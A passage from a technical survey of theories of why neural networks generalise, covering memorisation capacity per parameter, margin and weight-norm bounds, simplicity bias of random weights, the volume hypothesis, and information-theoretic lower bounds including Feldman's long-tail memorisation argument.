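Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights of copies saved at different points in training and looked for the smallest number of distinct weight values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They also estimated λ by adding noise during further training steps and measuring the average rise in loss. Copies with a higher estimated λ needed more values. Over much of training the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.98,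 though the fits leave out some of the copies.

This supports the link between λ and compression, but less precisely than the R² suggests. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, but the plot shows one for the number of values itself. The estimates of λ also depend on settings researchers choose. Urdshals and colleagues expect these estimates to differ from the true λ of a large transformer, which nobody knows.

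A more basic doubt about applying singular learning theory to deep learning is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the weights, while stochastic gradient descent follows one path to one setting. The introductory essay on the theory describes this as its author's biggest reservation, and adds that in practice no setting matches the true source exactly.

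*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) drops a different assumption, that new data come from the same source as the training data. It compares a Bayesian learner with any one setting w* of the weights. Let C be −log₂ of the share of weight settings whose predictions stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Over N examples, the learner's total error in bits is at most C + Nε plus the total error of w*. Choosing ε = 0 would remove the Nε term but could make C infinite.

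### How much a weight can store in practice

Morris and colleagues measured how much information a language model can actually store in its weights. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. They then trained GPT-2-style models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. To count the bits a model had memorised, they took the entropy of the dataset and subtracted the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions.

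Each model memorised small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower limit on what the architecture could store, since gradient descent may not find the best weights. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter increased the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added bits were not used for memorisation.

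Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored facts instead of random sequences. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts into varied English sentences. The five facts contain about 47 bits per person. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models across a range of sizes and architectures stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, while rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

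| Study | Data | Bits per weight | Bits stored | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 32 | 3.83 | 12% |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 16 | 3.51 | 22% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 8 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 4 | 0.7 | 18% |

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained their networks too briefly and tuned too few settings. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times, and searched for the narrowest network that could memorise all of them. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, which looks far better than a fixed number of bits per parameter.

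The d·b limit shows why the width alone is misleading. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, or about 700,000 bits. The network had only 4,617 weights outside its embedding table, which lists a set of numbers for each entity and relation. Storing the dataset in those weights alone would take 152 bits per weight, but each weight has only 32. The table grows with the number of entities, and for this dataset it contained 99% of all the weights. Counting every weight, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure despite the longer training.

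### What happens when the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text, where a model can learn general patterns as well as memorise. To separate the two, they counted as memorisation only the bits that a model saved compared with a larger model trained on much more text. As the training set grew, memorisation rose at first and then fell.

Performance on new text changed at about the same point. Test loss rose as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded that capacity, which is a form of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to learn general patterns. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

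They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and checked whether the models reproduced the rest exactly. Models trained on very small datasets always did. For models trained on the largest datasets, the success rate was almost the same on training sequences as on unseen sequences, so Morris and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to generalisation.

### Why capacity is not the information a network holds

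Capacity is the most that a model can memorise from any dataset. Researchers can measure it with random data because the model can't save space by finding a pattern. Capacity depends on the architecture and training method, so it is the same for real and random labels. If the small Inception network could store 3.6 bits per weight, like the language models, it could hold 5.9 million bits, about 36 times what it needs to memorise the random labels.

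Ordinary training also gives a model fewer chances to store information, because most facts in a large body of text appear far less often than 1,000 times and are mixed with other material. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful information as they did without the junk. Adding a marker similar to a website's name to the useful text raised this to half.

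Patterns in the data reduce how much a model has to store. Basareh and colleagues tested this with relations that work in both directions, such as "sibling of", so that half of the facts follow from the other half. With at least 360 facts, networks memorised these datasets at a smaller width than datasets of unrelated facts. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so a pattern in the data allows a smaller network only if the network learns it during training.

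## The case for weight norms and for a built-in preference for simple functions

Two other accounts also reject the number of weights as a measure of complexity. One instead measures how large the weights are. According to the other, networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions before any training. Both are closely linked to information, but the second conflicts with Achille and Soatto's claim that the information stays low because of training.

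### Margins and the size of the weights

Bartlett (1998) proved in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* that if a network has small weights and fits its training data closely, the size of the weights matters more than their number.

VC theory uses only whether each predicted label is right, while Bartlett also used the margin by which it is right. Suppose a two-class network outputs a number whose sign gives the class. The margin on a correctly classified example is the absolute value of that number, so an output of 0.8 for an example of class +1 has a margin of 0.8. Minimising squared error pushes the outputs towards +1 and −1, which gives most examples a sizeable margin.

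When a network classifies examples with a margin, small changes in its output don't change the classifications, so a wide network with small weights can be replaced by a much narrower one that approximates it. Suppose a network has one hidden layer whose units output values between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of its output weights add up to A. We can approximate it by picking k hidden units at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of their output weights, multiplying each unit's output by A or −A to match the sign of its weight, and averaging the results. On any input, this average typically differs from the network's output by at most A/√k. With A = 10 and a tolerance of 0.5, 400 units are enough, whether the original network has a thousand units or a million.

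Bartlett's proof uses a version of this argument. The conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives a bound that holds for every network in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Test error is at most the share of training examples that are wrong or have a margin below γ, plus

√[ (2/n)(F ln(50en/F) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)) ].

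F, the fat-shattering dimension, replaces the VC dimension. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the networks can label in every possible way while keeping each output at least γ/16 above or below some reference value for that input. For networks with one hidden layer, F is at most proportional to (A/γ)² times the input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden units. F can be finite even when the VC dimension is infinite.

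This is consistent with the lower bounds from VC theory. Networks with small weights can't fit many random labels with a large margin, so the first term of Bartlett's bound would be large on such data.

The ratio of the weight norm A to the margin γ matters here, rather than A alone, because doubling the output weights doubles every margin without changing any label.

The bound is a weak numerical guarantee. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term is 13 percentage points when F is 1, and it passes 100 points before F reaches 90. The guarantee weakens with depth, because Bartlett's limit on F for a network with l layers contains the factor (cA)^(l(l+1)), where c is a constant. If A is 2 and we ignore c, this factor is about 4,000 for three layers and 10³³ for ten.

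Bartlett noted that his result supports weight decay. But the small Inception network generalised well without it, so a norm-based explanation works only if training keeps the weights small by other means. Musat lists several possible means from earlier research, including gradient noise, the choice of starting weights and early stopping.

### Minimum norm and program length

Bartlett's theorem limits how many labellings small weights can produce, but it doesn't connect small weights with simple functions. Musat proves such a connection for looped transformers. A looped transformer applies one transformer block repeatedly until it halts, working on a list of tokens that grows by one at each step. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed increment and lies within a fixed range.

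Measure each weight in units of that step, and let N be the sum of the weights' absolute values (or of their squares, since the theorem covers both). If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, the smallest N among all networks that compute it satisfies

N ≈ K / log₂ K,

where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The proof works in both directions.

1. From weights to a program: every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to N, so there are at most N of them. A program can delete the unused units and list the position of each remaining weight, at about log₂ N bits apiece. The function therefore has a program of about N log₂ N bits.
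2. From a program to weights: a large matrix with only a few non-zero entries can store a program in the positions of those entries, again at about log₂ N bits apiece. A small circuit reads the positions. The loop lets the network run any program, as a Turing machine can.

In the second step, nearly all the weights are zero and most of the others equal one step, so the norm effectively counts the non-zero weights. Baum and Haussler's older guarantee also allowed such a count. Musat's theorem also shows that the smallest possible count tracks program length.

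The approximation becomes accurate only slowly as the program gets longer. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but Musat's construction stores it in about 375,000 non-zero entries. For a trillion bits, the construction still uses about twice as many entries as the formula gives.

Applying the Occam bound to the program in the first step gives a guarantee for any network of this class that fits n training examples perfectly and halts on every input:

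test error < (N log₂ N + C·N + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Zero weights add nothing to N, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the network. For instance, if 1,000 weights equal plus or minus one step and the rest are zero, the bound on the error with a million training examples is about 1.0% plus 0.1% times C. The theorem guarantees that the constant C exists but doesn't give its value, so the bound can't be computed as a number.

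Musat also proves that, with a suitably chosen penalty on the norm, the weights at the global minimum of the training objective compress the training data almost as well as the shortest combination of a program and its corrections. The theorem doesn't cover whether gradient descent gets anywhere near that minimum, and it applies only to looped networks that can run any program.

The result also does not extend from the smallest weights to random ones. Suppose we draw the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from one distribution, which may change with network size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. Musat leaves open whether the first kind of distribution might still favour short programs in some other way.

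### What random weights compute

The evidence that random weights favour simple functions is better for ordinary networks without loops. The parameter–function map assigns a function to each setting of a network's weights. Many settings give the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others. P(f) is the probability that a network computes the function f when its weights are drawn at random, as a developer would draw them before training.

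The effect appears in a single threshold unit with two inputs, each +1 or −1, whose two weights and threshold are drawn from the same bell curve centered at zero. There are 16 ways to assign a yes or no to the four possible input pairs, and the exact probability of each follows from symmetry.

| Functions | How many | P(f) for each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or dependent on one input | 6 | 10.8% |
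| Dependent on both inputs, such as "and" | 8 | 4.4% |
| "Exactly one is +1", and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

Even here, the functions that ignore at least one input are more than twice as likely as those that use both. The differences are much larger in deep networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) studied functions that take seven binary inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions.

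In one experiment, the weights of a ten-layer network were drawn at random 100 million times, and the function computed by each draw was recorded. Each function was written as a string of 128 outputs, and its complexity K was measured by how well a Lempel–Ziv method, which exploits repeated patterns, could compress that string. This measure was a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. The probability P(f) that a random draw computed a function f fell roughly exponentially as K increased.

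The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so a preference for simple functions has to be strong to outweigh the greater number of complex ones. If the probability of drawing a particular function falls like 2^(−K), the two trends cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only like 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at each level grows exponentially with K, and functions of complexity 100 are together 32 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

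### What happened when the preference changed

Earlier studies found a preference for simple functions but could not vary it to test whether it caused good generalisation. Mingard and colleagues used units with a smooth S-shaped response (tanh), which let them vary the preference by changing the spread of the random weights. With a spread of 1, the randomly drawn functions covered all levels of complexity about equally. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that most draws were complex.

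They then trained both networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs without error and tested them on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit such a training set, and picking one uniformly at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 8 made many more errors than the one with a spread of 1, and it usually settled on functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

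Another test capped the complexity of the functions a learner could return. Once the cap was high enough to include the target, raising it further increased the uniform learner's error in proportion. The higher cap made little difference to the network with a spread of 1, which rarely chose complex functions.

Changing the spread also changes where gradient descent starts, so the poor results might have come from training rather than from P(f). To separate the two, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training from random draws alone. By Bayes' rule, if we keep only the random networks that fit the training set, the probability of each remaining function is proportional to P(f). A function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs has roughly an 8% chance of fitting 64 training examples, while one that is wrong on half the inputs has almost none. For each level of complexity, they multiplied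 the probability of drawing a function at that level by the average chance of fitting the training set among the five most accurate functions there.

They compared these predictions with the functions that gradient descent found from 1,000 random starts, for three targets and several training set sizes. The predictions matched the main trends for both networks. This is good evidence that P(f) largely determines how complex the trained function will be in this task, though the comparison is between levels of complexity, not individual functions.

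The evidence from images is less direct, because the networks were too large for the researchers to repeat the calculation with Bayes' rule. In fully connected networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a wider spread of weights again led to more complex random functions and more test errors. The difference shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, as it had for complex targets in the small task.

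### From P(f) to bits

The probabilities P(f) add up to 1, so they can replace the shares 2^(−L) in the Occam bound. A function with P(f) = 2^(−20), or about one in a million, then has a description of 20 bits. If it fits 1,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that

test error ≤ (20 ln 2 + ln 20) / 1,000 = (13.86 + 3.00) / 1,000 ≈ 1.7%.

The number of weights doesn't matter as long as we fix the architecture and the distribution of its random weights before seeing the data. If all 2¹²⁸ functions in the Boolean task were equally likely, each would take 128 bits to specify, and 64 examples would give a useless limit of 143% on the error rate.

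The same calculation connects P(f) to the information in the weights. Let P(fit) be the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. If we draw weights until they fit, the KL divergence from the original distribution to that of the accepted weights is exactly

log₂(1/P(fit)) bits.

With n random yes-or-no labels, P(fit) averages 2^(−n), because each draw fits exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible labellings. Fitting random labels therefore usually takes at least about n bits, while fitting labels that follow a simple rule may take far fewer. So this measure can distinguish the two kinds of label, as the random-label experiment requires.

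Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe the guarantee in terms of search. If one draw in a million computes the target function, repeated drawing will try about a million candidates before it stops. The learner behaves as if it had only about a million functions to choose from, although the architecture can compute far more.

### The weight of near-correct solutions

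P(f) counts only the settings that compute exactly one function. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025), in *The Universality Lens*, count all the settings that come close to the truth. They study a learner that averages the predictions of every setting of the weights, starting from a nearly uniform distribution and giving more weight to the settings that predict the data well. Let W be the share of the initial distribution whose predictions are within ε² of the true source, measured by KL divergence in bits per example. Over n examples, the learner's average excess loss is at most

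ε² + (1/n) log₂(1/W).

The proof is short. The learner's average includes the near-correct settings, so the probability it gives the data is at least W times the average probability those settings give. The factor W adds at most log₂(1/W) bits to the total loss, or log₂(1/W)/n bits per example. The near-correct settings lose at most ε² bits per example. For instance, if one setting in a million (about 2^(−20)) is within 0.01 bits of the truth, then over 1,000 examples the learner loses at most 20/1,000 + 0.01 = 0.03 bits per example compared with someone who knows the source.

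W resembles the share V(ε) from singular learning theory, but Feder and colleagues measure simplicity by the share itself rather than by how fast it shrinks. A source is simple for an architecture if W is large, and the same source may be complex for another. They argue that in linear models every solution has about the same W, while in deep networks W varies widely because many settings give the same function. A deep network can therefore learn a simple source from little data and still represent a complex one.

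The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights matches the source exactly, though Feder and colleagues sketch an extension that drops this assumption. The theorem applies to an average over all settings, but developers usually train a single network. Feder and colleagues suggest approximating the average by adding noise to gradient descent and combining several trained networks.

### Fitting networks without gradient descent

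If solutions that generalise well take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data, almost any method of finding a fit should find one of them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues called this the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023). They tested it with "guess and check", which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and redraws them all until the network labels every training example correctly.

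The network, a small convolutional design called LeNet, had more than 10,000 weights, and each training set had between 2 and 32 images from two classes. Chiang and colleagues also confirmed that some settings of the weights fit the training images but misclassify all 10,000 test images, though guess and check rarely found settings that bad. The guess-and-check networks did much better than linear models, and about as well as networks trained by gradient descent with a similar training loss. When Chiang and colleagues compared networks without matching their training loss, gradient descent did much better, because most of the guess-and-check networks had a higher loss.

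In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in the comparison. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for gradient descent. They produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the labels are correct, and training almost stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, training 2,000 networks with each method.

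| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Changing the scale of the starting weights has no effect on guess and check, because scaling a layer of this network doesn't change the labels it outputs. So P(f) stayed the same while the accuracy of gradient descent rose by almost 13 points. P(f) can't be the whole explanation, at least for very small training sets.

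### Whether training or architecture keeps the information low

Achille and Soatto argue that the noise in stochastic gradient descent limits the information in the weights by favouring flat minima. The rival view is that the architecture and the structure of the data already make a low-information solution likely, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way of finding it. Mingard and colleagues use P(f) to explain why large networks generalise at all, but accept that training may help explain why some generalise better than others.

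Peleg and Hein's results fit this division quite well. Guessing between two digits gives about 50% accuracy, random weights that fit 16 images give 83%, and properly initialized gradient descent adds 13 or 14 points.

However, gradient descent doesn't gain these extra points by storing less information, if we measure information against the distribution of random weights. Of all the ways to choose weights that fit the training set perfectly, guess and check has the lowest possible KL divergence from that distribution, log₂(1/P(fit)). Gradient descent's divergence can't be lower, yet its networks were more accurate. Gradient descent could still store less information relative to a prior that favoured other features of a good solution, such as a large margin. Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent reached larger margins and credited these with the improvement, so Bartlett's measure could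 plausibly explain what P(f) leaves out.

The advantage of gradient descent may also depend on the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues point out that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, because guess and check quickly becomes too slow as examples are added. They also note that other researchers had found support for the volume hypothesis in larger datasets. To study the range in between, they used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of settings. Their basic network has 75,958 weights, far too many to list every setting, so they estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm from physics. This is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited.

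Almost all the settings that fit every training example had about the same test accuracy, so a random sample from them would almost certainly have that accuracy too. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with that of gradient training for 30, 300 and 600 examples, using three architectures and two sets of small images. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the number of training examples grew.

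*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) suggests a reason. They measured the volumes of minima for different amounts of training data. With little data, minima that would generalise well already exist, but some are sharp and have such small volumes that training is unlikely to find them. Adding data makes these minima relatively large. On this account, much of the effect that Achille and Soatto attribute to training comes from the data. But a network with two-valued weights trained on 600 examples is still far from an ordinary image classifier, so the experiments don't settle which matters more in the networks people use.

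The effect of width is also unsettled. Chiang and colleagues reported that wider networks did better under guess and check. Peleg and Hein object that the normalised loss in that experiment isn't comparable between widths. In their own tests, extra width improved gradient descent and left guess and check mostly unaffected, while extra depth hurt both. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified network model that multiplies several matrices together. It proves that guess and check improves with depth in this model but gets worse with width, eventually becoming inferior to gradient descent.

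## The case that good learning can need much information

Peleg and Hein's results suggest that storing less information doesn't always make a network more accurate. The bounds of Xu and Raginsky and of McAllester are consistent with this. They show that low information implies a small generalisation gap, not that a network that predicts well must hold little information. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a low test error. A network that ignores its training data holds no information about it and has no gap on average, but its test error is usually high.

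Several theorems describe tasks where a learner must retain a lot of information to be accurate, so low information can't be the general explanation of good learning.

### Finding a threshold

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, proved that low information is enough to make a large gap unlikely, as well as to keep the average gap small. For example, a learner that reveals 100 bits about 50,000 examples has at most about a 10% chance of a gap above 10 points. They also found a very easy task on which many learners must reveal more and more information as the range of inputs grows.

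The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N. The correct answer is "no" below some unknown threshold and "yes" from the threshold upwards. A learner only has to choose a threshold above the largest "no" in its sample and no higher than the smallest "yes". The VC dimension is 1, so the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on N. But for any learner that outputs a threshold and makes no training errors, there is a source of data on which it reveals at least

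c · (log₂ log₂ N) / n² bits,

where c is a constant. For a learner without randomness, the proof goes as follows.

1. Consider samples in which n − 2 of the examples are the number 1, labelled "no", and the other two are i, labelled "no", and a larger number j, labelled "yes". The learner's threshold must lie above i and no higher than j. Write it in row i and column j of a table.
2. Some row or column contains many different thresholds. To see this, split the range of inputs in half. Take the most varied row from the part of the table where i and j are both in the lower half, and the most varied column from the part where both are in the upper half. The threshold where they cross is in one half or the other, so it is a new value for either the column or the row. Each doubling of N therefore adds a value, and the number of values grows like log₂ N.
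3. Suppose that row i is the varied one. Choose a source that usually produces 1, occasionally produces i, and otherwise picks at random among the columns that give different thresholds. When the sample has the form in step 1, the learner's threshold reveals which j it saw, and this takes about log₂ log₂ N bits. Samples of this form have a probability of order 1/n².

*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removes the factor of 1/n², using the fact that shuffling the examples before training can't increase the information. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, adds that he and Shay Moran proved the information is also unbounded for learners whose output isn't a threshold. Xu and Raginsky's bound therefore gives no guarantee on this task if the inputs can be any real numbers.

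In practice little information is needed, because log₂ log₂ N grows very slowly and is only 6 bits for 64-bit numbers. Bassily and colleagues show that a learner picking randomly among the thresholds that fit its sample reveals at most about one bit more than log₂ log₂ N. With 7 bits and 1,000 examples, Xu and Raginsky's bound limits the average gap between training and test error to 5 percentage points, which is a useful guarantee.

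The result also depends on the learner not being given the input distribution. When the distribution is given, Bassily and colleagues construct a learner for any class of rules with VC dimension V that makes no training errors and reveals only about V log n bits. The learner prepares a short list of rules before seeing the training data, spaced closely enough for that distribution, and outputs one that fits the data.

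### Conditional mutual information

Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a measure in 2020 that avoids the problem with thresholds. It uses 2n examples arranged in n pairs, with a coin flip for each pair deciding which member goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, measures how much the trained weights reveal about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as what the weights leak about which examples were for training and which for testing. Each coin flip is one bit, so the CMI is never more than n bits. The average gap is at most a constant times √(CMI/n).

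A learner can put its threshold at the smallest "yes" in its sample. The threshold is then one of the 2n numbers, unless the sample contained no "yes". With 1,000 training examples, it therefore reveals at most 11 bits to anyone who can already see all 2n numbers, even if the inputs are real numbers with infinitely many digits.

Another way to avoid the problem is to measure how much information the predictions, rather than the weights, contain about the coin flips. The predictions can be computed from the weights and the inputs, so they can't contain more of this information than the weights do. A class with VC dimension V can label the 2n inputs in only a limited number of ways, so when 2n is larger than V, the predicted labels contain at most V log₂(2en/V) bits about the coin flips, however many digits the weights have. This limit doesn't help for a network that can fit any labels, and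 one would have to measure the information directly.

CMI has a weakness with deterministic methods. For the average of 100 measurements from a Gaussian source, the mutual information is infinite. The CMI is finite but reaches its maximum of 100 bits, because each of the 2^100 ways to choose one measurement from every pair gives a different average. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) discusses a version that measures how much the output reveals about each pair's coin flip to someone who sees only that pair, then adds up the amounts. For the average, the total is only about 0.4 bits.

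### Learning in many dimensions

The lower bounds that still apply to these measures come from stochastic convex optimisation, a simplified model of training. The weights are a point w in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Each example defines a loss that is a convex function of the weights (its graph never curves downwards), and its slope never exceeds a fixed limit. The learner tries to find weights whose average loss on new examples is within ε of the best possible.

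In this setting, some methods that fit the training set well still overfit unless the number of examples grows with d. Stochastic gradient descent needs only about 1/ε² examples, however large d is. As in deep learning, the training method matters, and the number of weights doesn't determine how much data a good method needs.

Livni proved that for every learner that reaches a small ε with n examples, there is a source on which

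I(w;D) ≥ c · d / (ε⁵n⁶),

ignoring logarithmic factors. For a given accuracy and amount of data, the information must grow in proportion to the number of weights. A finer version of the argument shows that the best guarantee Xu and Raginsky's bound can give here is of order √(d/n). Standard theory already gives this guarantee for any method that minimises training loss, without measuring information at all. On these tasks, counting bits is no better than counting parameters.

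In these simple tasks, each example z is a list of d coordinates, each either +1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between the weights w and z. The best weights are the average of all the examples the source could produce. Suppose there are a million coordinates and 1,000 training examples, a fair coin flip decides the sign of each coordinate, and the learner outputs the average of its training examples. Its expected loss is only 0.001 above the best possible, but each coordinate of the average holds about 6 bits of information on the data, or about 6 million bits in total.

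Adding noise doesn't solve this problem here, although it did for the average of single numbers. Noise as large as the sampling error leaves half a bit of information per coordinate, or 500,000 bits in total. For a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky's bound would then be about 13. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require noise with 25,000 times the variance of the sampling error. That much noise would raise the loss by 25, whereas setting every weight to zero gives a loss of only 1.

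If the coins were known to be fair, a learner could output zeros and reveal nothing about its sample. Livni's proof therefore gives every coordinate an unknown bias. It uses a result from privacy research, the fingerprinting lemma, which implies that any estimate close to the true biases must be correlated with the sample it came from. Each of the d coordinates therefore reveals a little about the sample. The constant c in the proof is so small that the formula guarantees even one bit only when d exceeds roughly 10²⁸. The theorem shows how information grows with d but gives little indication of the amount in any real network.

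Livni left open whether CMI would give better guarantees. A single example has d coordinates, so a learner could hold d bits by storing one example, whereas CMI is at most one bit per example. Attias and colleagues proved that CMI fails too. For every learner that comes within ε of the best loss, there is a source on which its CMI is at least of order 1/ε². The best methods need this same order of examples, so their guarantee √(CMI/n) stays at a constant level however accurate they are. Attias and colleagues also proved this lower bound for the version of CMI that treats examples one at a time.

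In the example with a million coordinates, the average loss is only 0.002 lower on a training example than on a new one. But the loss on new examples varies by about 0.00006, so this difference is enough to identify nearly every training example. The CMI is close to its maximum of 1,000 bits because it measures whether someone can detect a difference, regardless of its size. Measuring only the information in the losses doesn't help, because the losses reveal which examples were in the training set. Attias and colleagues prove that on certain tasks, an adversary can identify a constant fraction of the training set of any learner that uses data as efficiently as possible, while rarely mistaking a new example for a training example.

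A learner can reduce its CMI by discarding data. With a million examples, the best methods get within about 0.001 of the lowest loss, ignoring constants, but have no useful CMI guarantee. If a learner keeps only 1,000 of the examples, its excess loss and CMI guarantee are both about 0.03. The theorem implies that no learner can match the best accuracy with a much lower CMI.

It is unclear how much of this applies to neural networks. Their loss is not convex, and the CMI result requires d to be at least of order n² log n. Ignoring constants, that is about 27 billion weights for 50,000 examples, but the small Inception network has 1.65 million.

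### Categories seen only once

In the convex tasks the gap is small, and the measures of information overestimate it. On other tasks, the most accurate learner has a large gap. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this is common with images and text because their categories have a long tail. A class such as "bird" contains subtypes that differ in species, angle and background, and a few of these are common while a great many are rare.

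Suppose we train a classifier with ten classes on 1,000 photographs. Common subtypes make up 75% of all photographs, and the classifier learns these perfectly. The rest belong to the subtypes in the table. The classifier labels one of these correctly if its subtype appeared in the training set, and otherwise guesses with a 10% chance of being right.

| Subtypes | How many | Frequency of each | Number seen exactly once | Share of new photographs these cover |
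|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% |
| Very rare | 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% |

Memorising the labels of the 74 uncommon photographs helps because more photographs of the same subtypes will turn up, while memorising the other 50 achieves almost nothing. But each of these subtypes appears only once in the training data, so the classifier has no way to separate the two groups and must memorise all 124 labels to get the benefit.

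| | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises photographs seen once | 0% | 11.1% | 11.1 points |
| Guesses on photographs seen once | 11.1% | 17.7% | 6.7 points |

The classifier that memorises has the larger gap and the lower test error.

Feldman defines memorisation as the chance that a learner labels a training example correctly, minus the chance that it would do so if that example were removed from the training set. On average, this difference equals the generalisation gap. His main theorem implies that

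expected error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a subtype, given that it appeared exactly once. In the example τ is 0.0006, and a classifier that guesses gets 111 of these photographs wrong, which accounts for the 6.7 points of extra error. Feldman also considers 50,000 examples from 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their subtype. Failing to fit them costs about 7 points, when the best possible error with ten classes is about 15%.

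The argument also applies to wrong labels. If a photograph is the only one of its subtype and its label is more likely to be right than any other label, the learner does best to memorise it, even though a few such labels will be wrong. The learner doesn't need to memorise a wrong label on a common subtype, because the other examples show what the label should be.

This result applies to any measure of information, whether it is based on the weights, the predictions or CMI. The classifier that memorises has a gap of 11.1 points, so any valid bound on its gap must be at least that large.

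Achille and Soatto's formula can accommodate the example, because the correct label of a rare subtype is a property of the source and so counts as useful information. But their penalty on total information can't separate useful labels from random ones. Memorising a label seen only once, whether correct or random, lowers the cross-entropy by as many bits as it adds to the weights, so any β above 1 discourages both.

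The experimental evidence mostly supports Feldman. He and Chiyuan Zhang looked for memorised examples in standard image collections and found both mislabelled images and unusual but correctly labelled ones. Removing these examples from the training set significantly lowered accuracy. They also found many cases where one memorised training image was needed to classify a similar-looking test image.

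Results from differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can affect the result, also support this view. Feldman cites an experiment in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers. Some of this loss may come from the noise that private training adds. But he also cites evidence that the images these networks get wrong are mainly outliers and unusual cases, as his theory predicts.

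One study found that some regularisers made networks worse at fitting random labels without much effect on their accuracy with real ones, and concluded that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they were still memorising. Only two regularisers stopped the networks from fitting the training set completely, and with those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

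*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples may also help a network by letting it combine their features.

### Keeping irrelevant details

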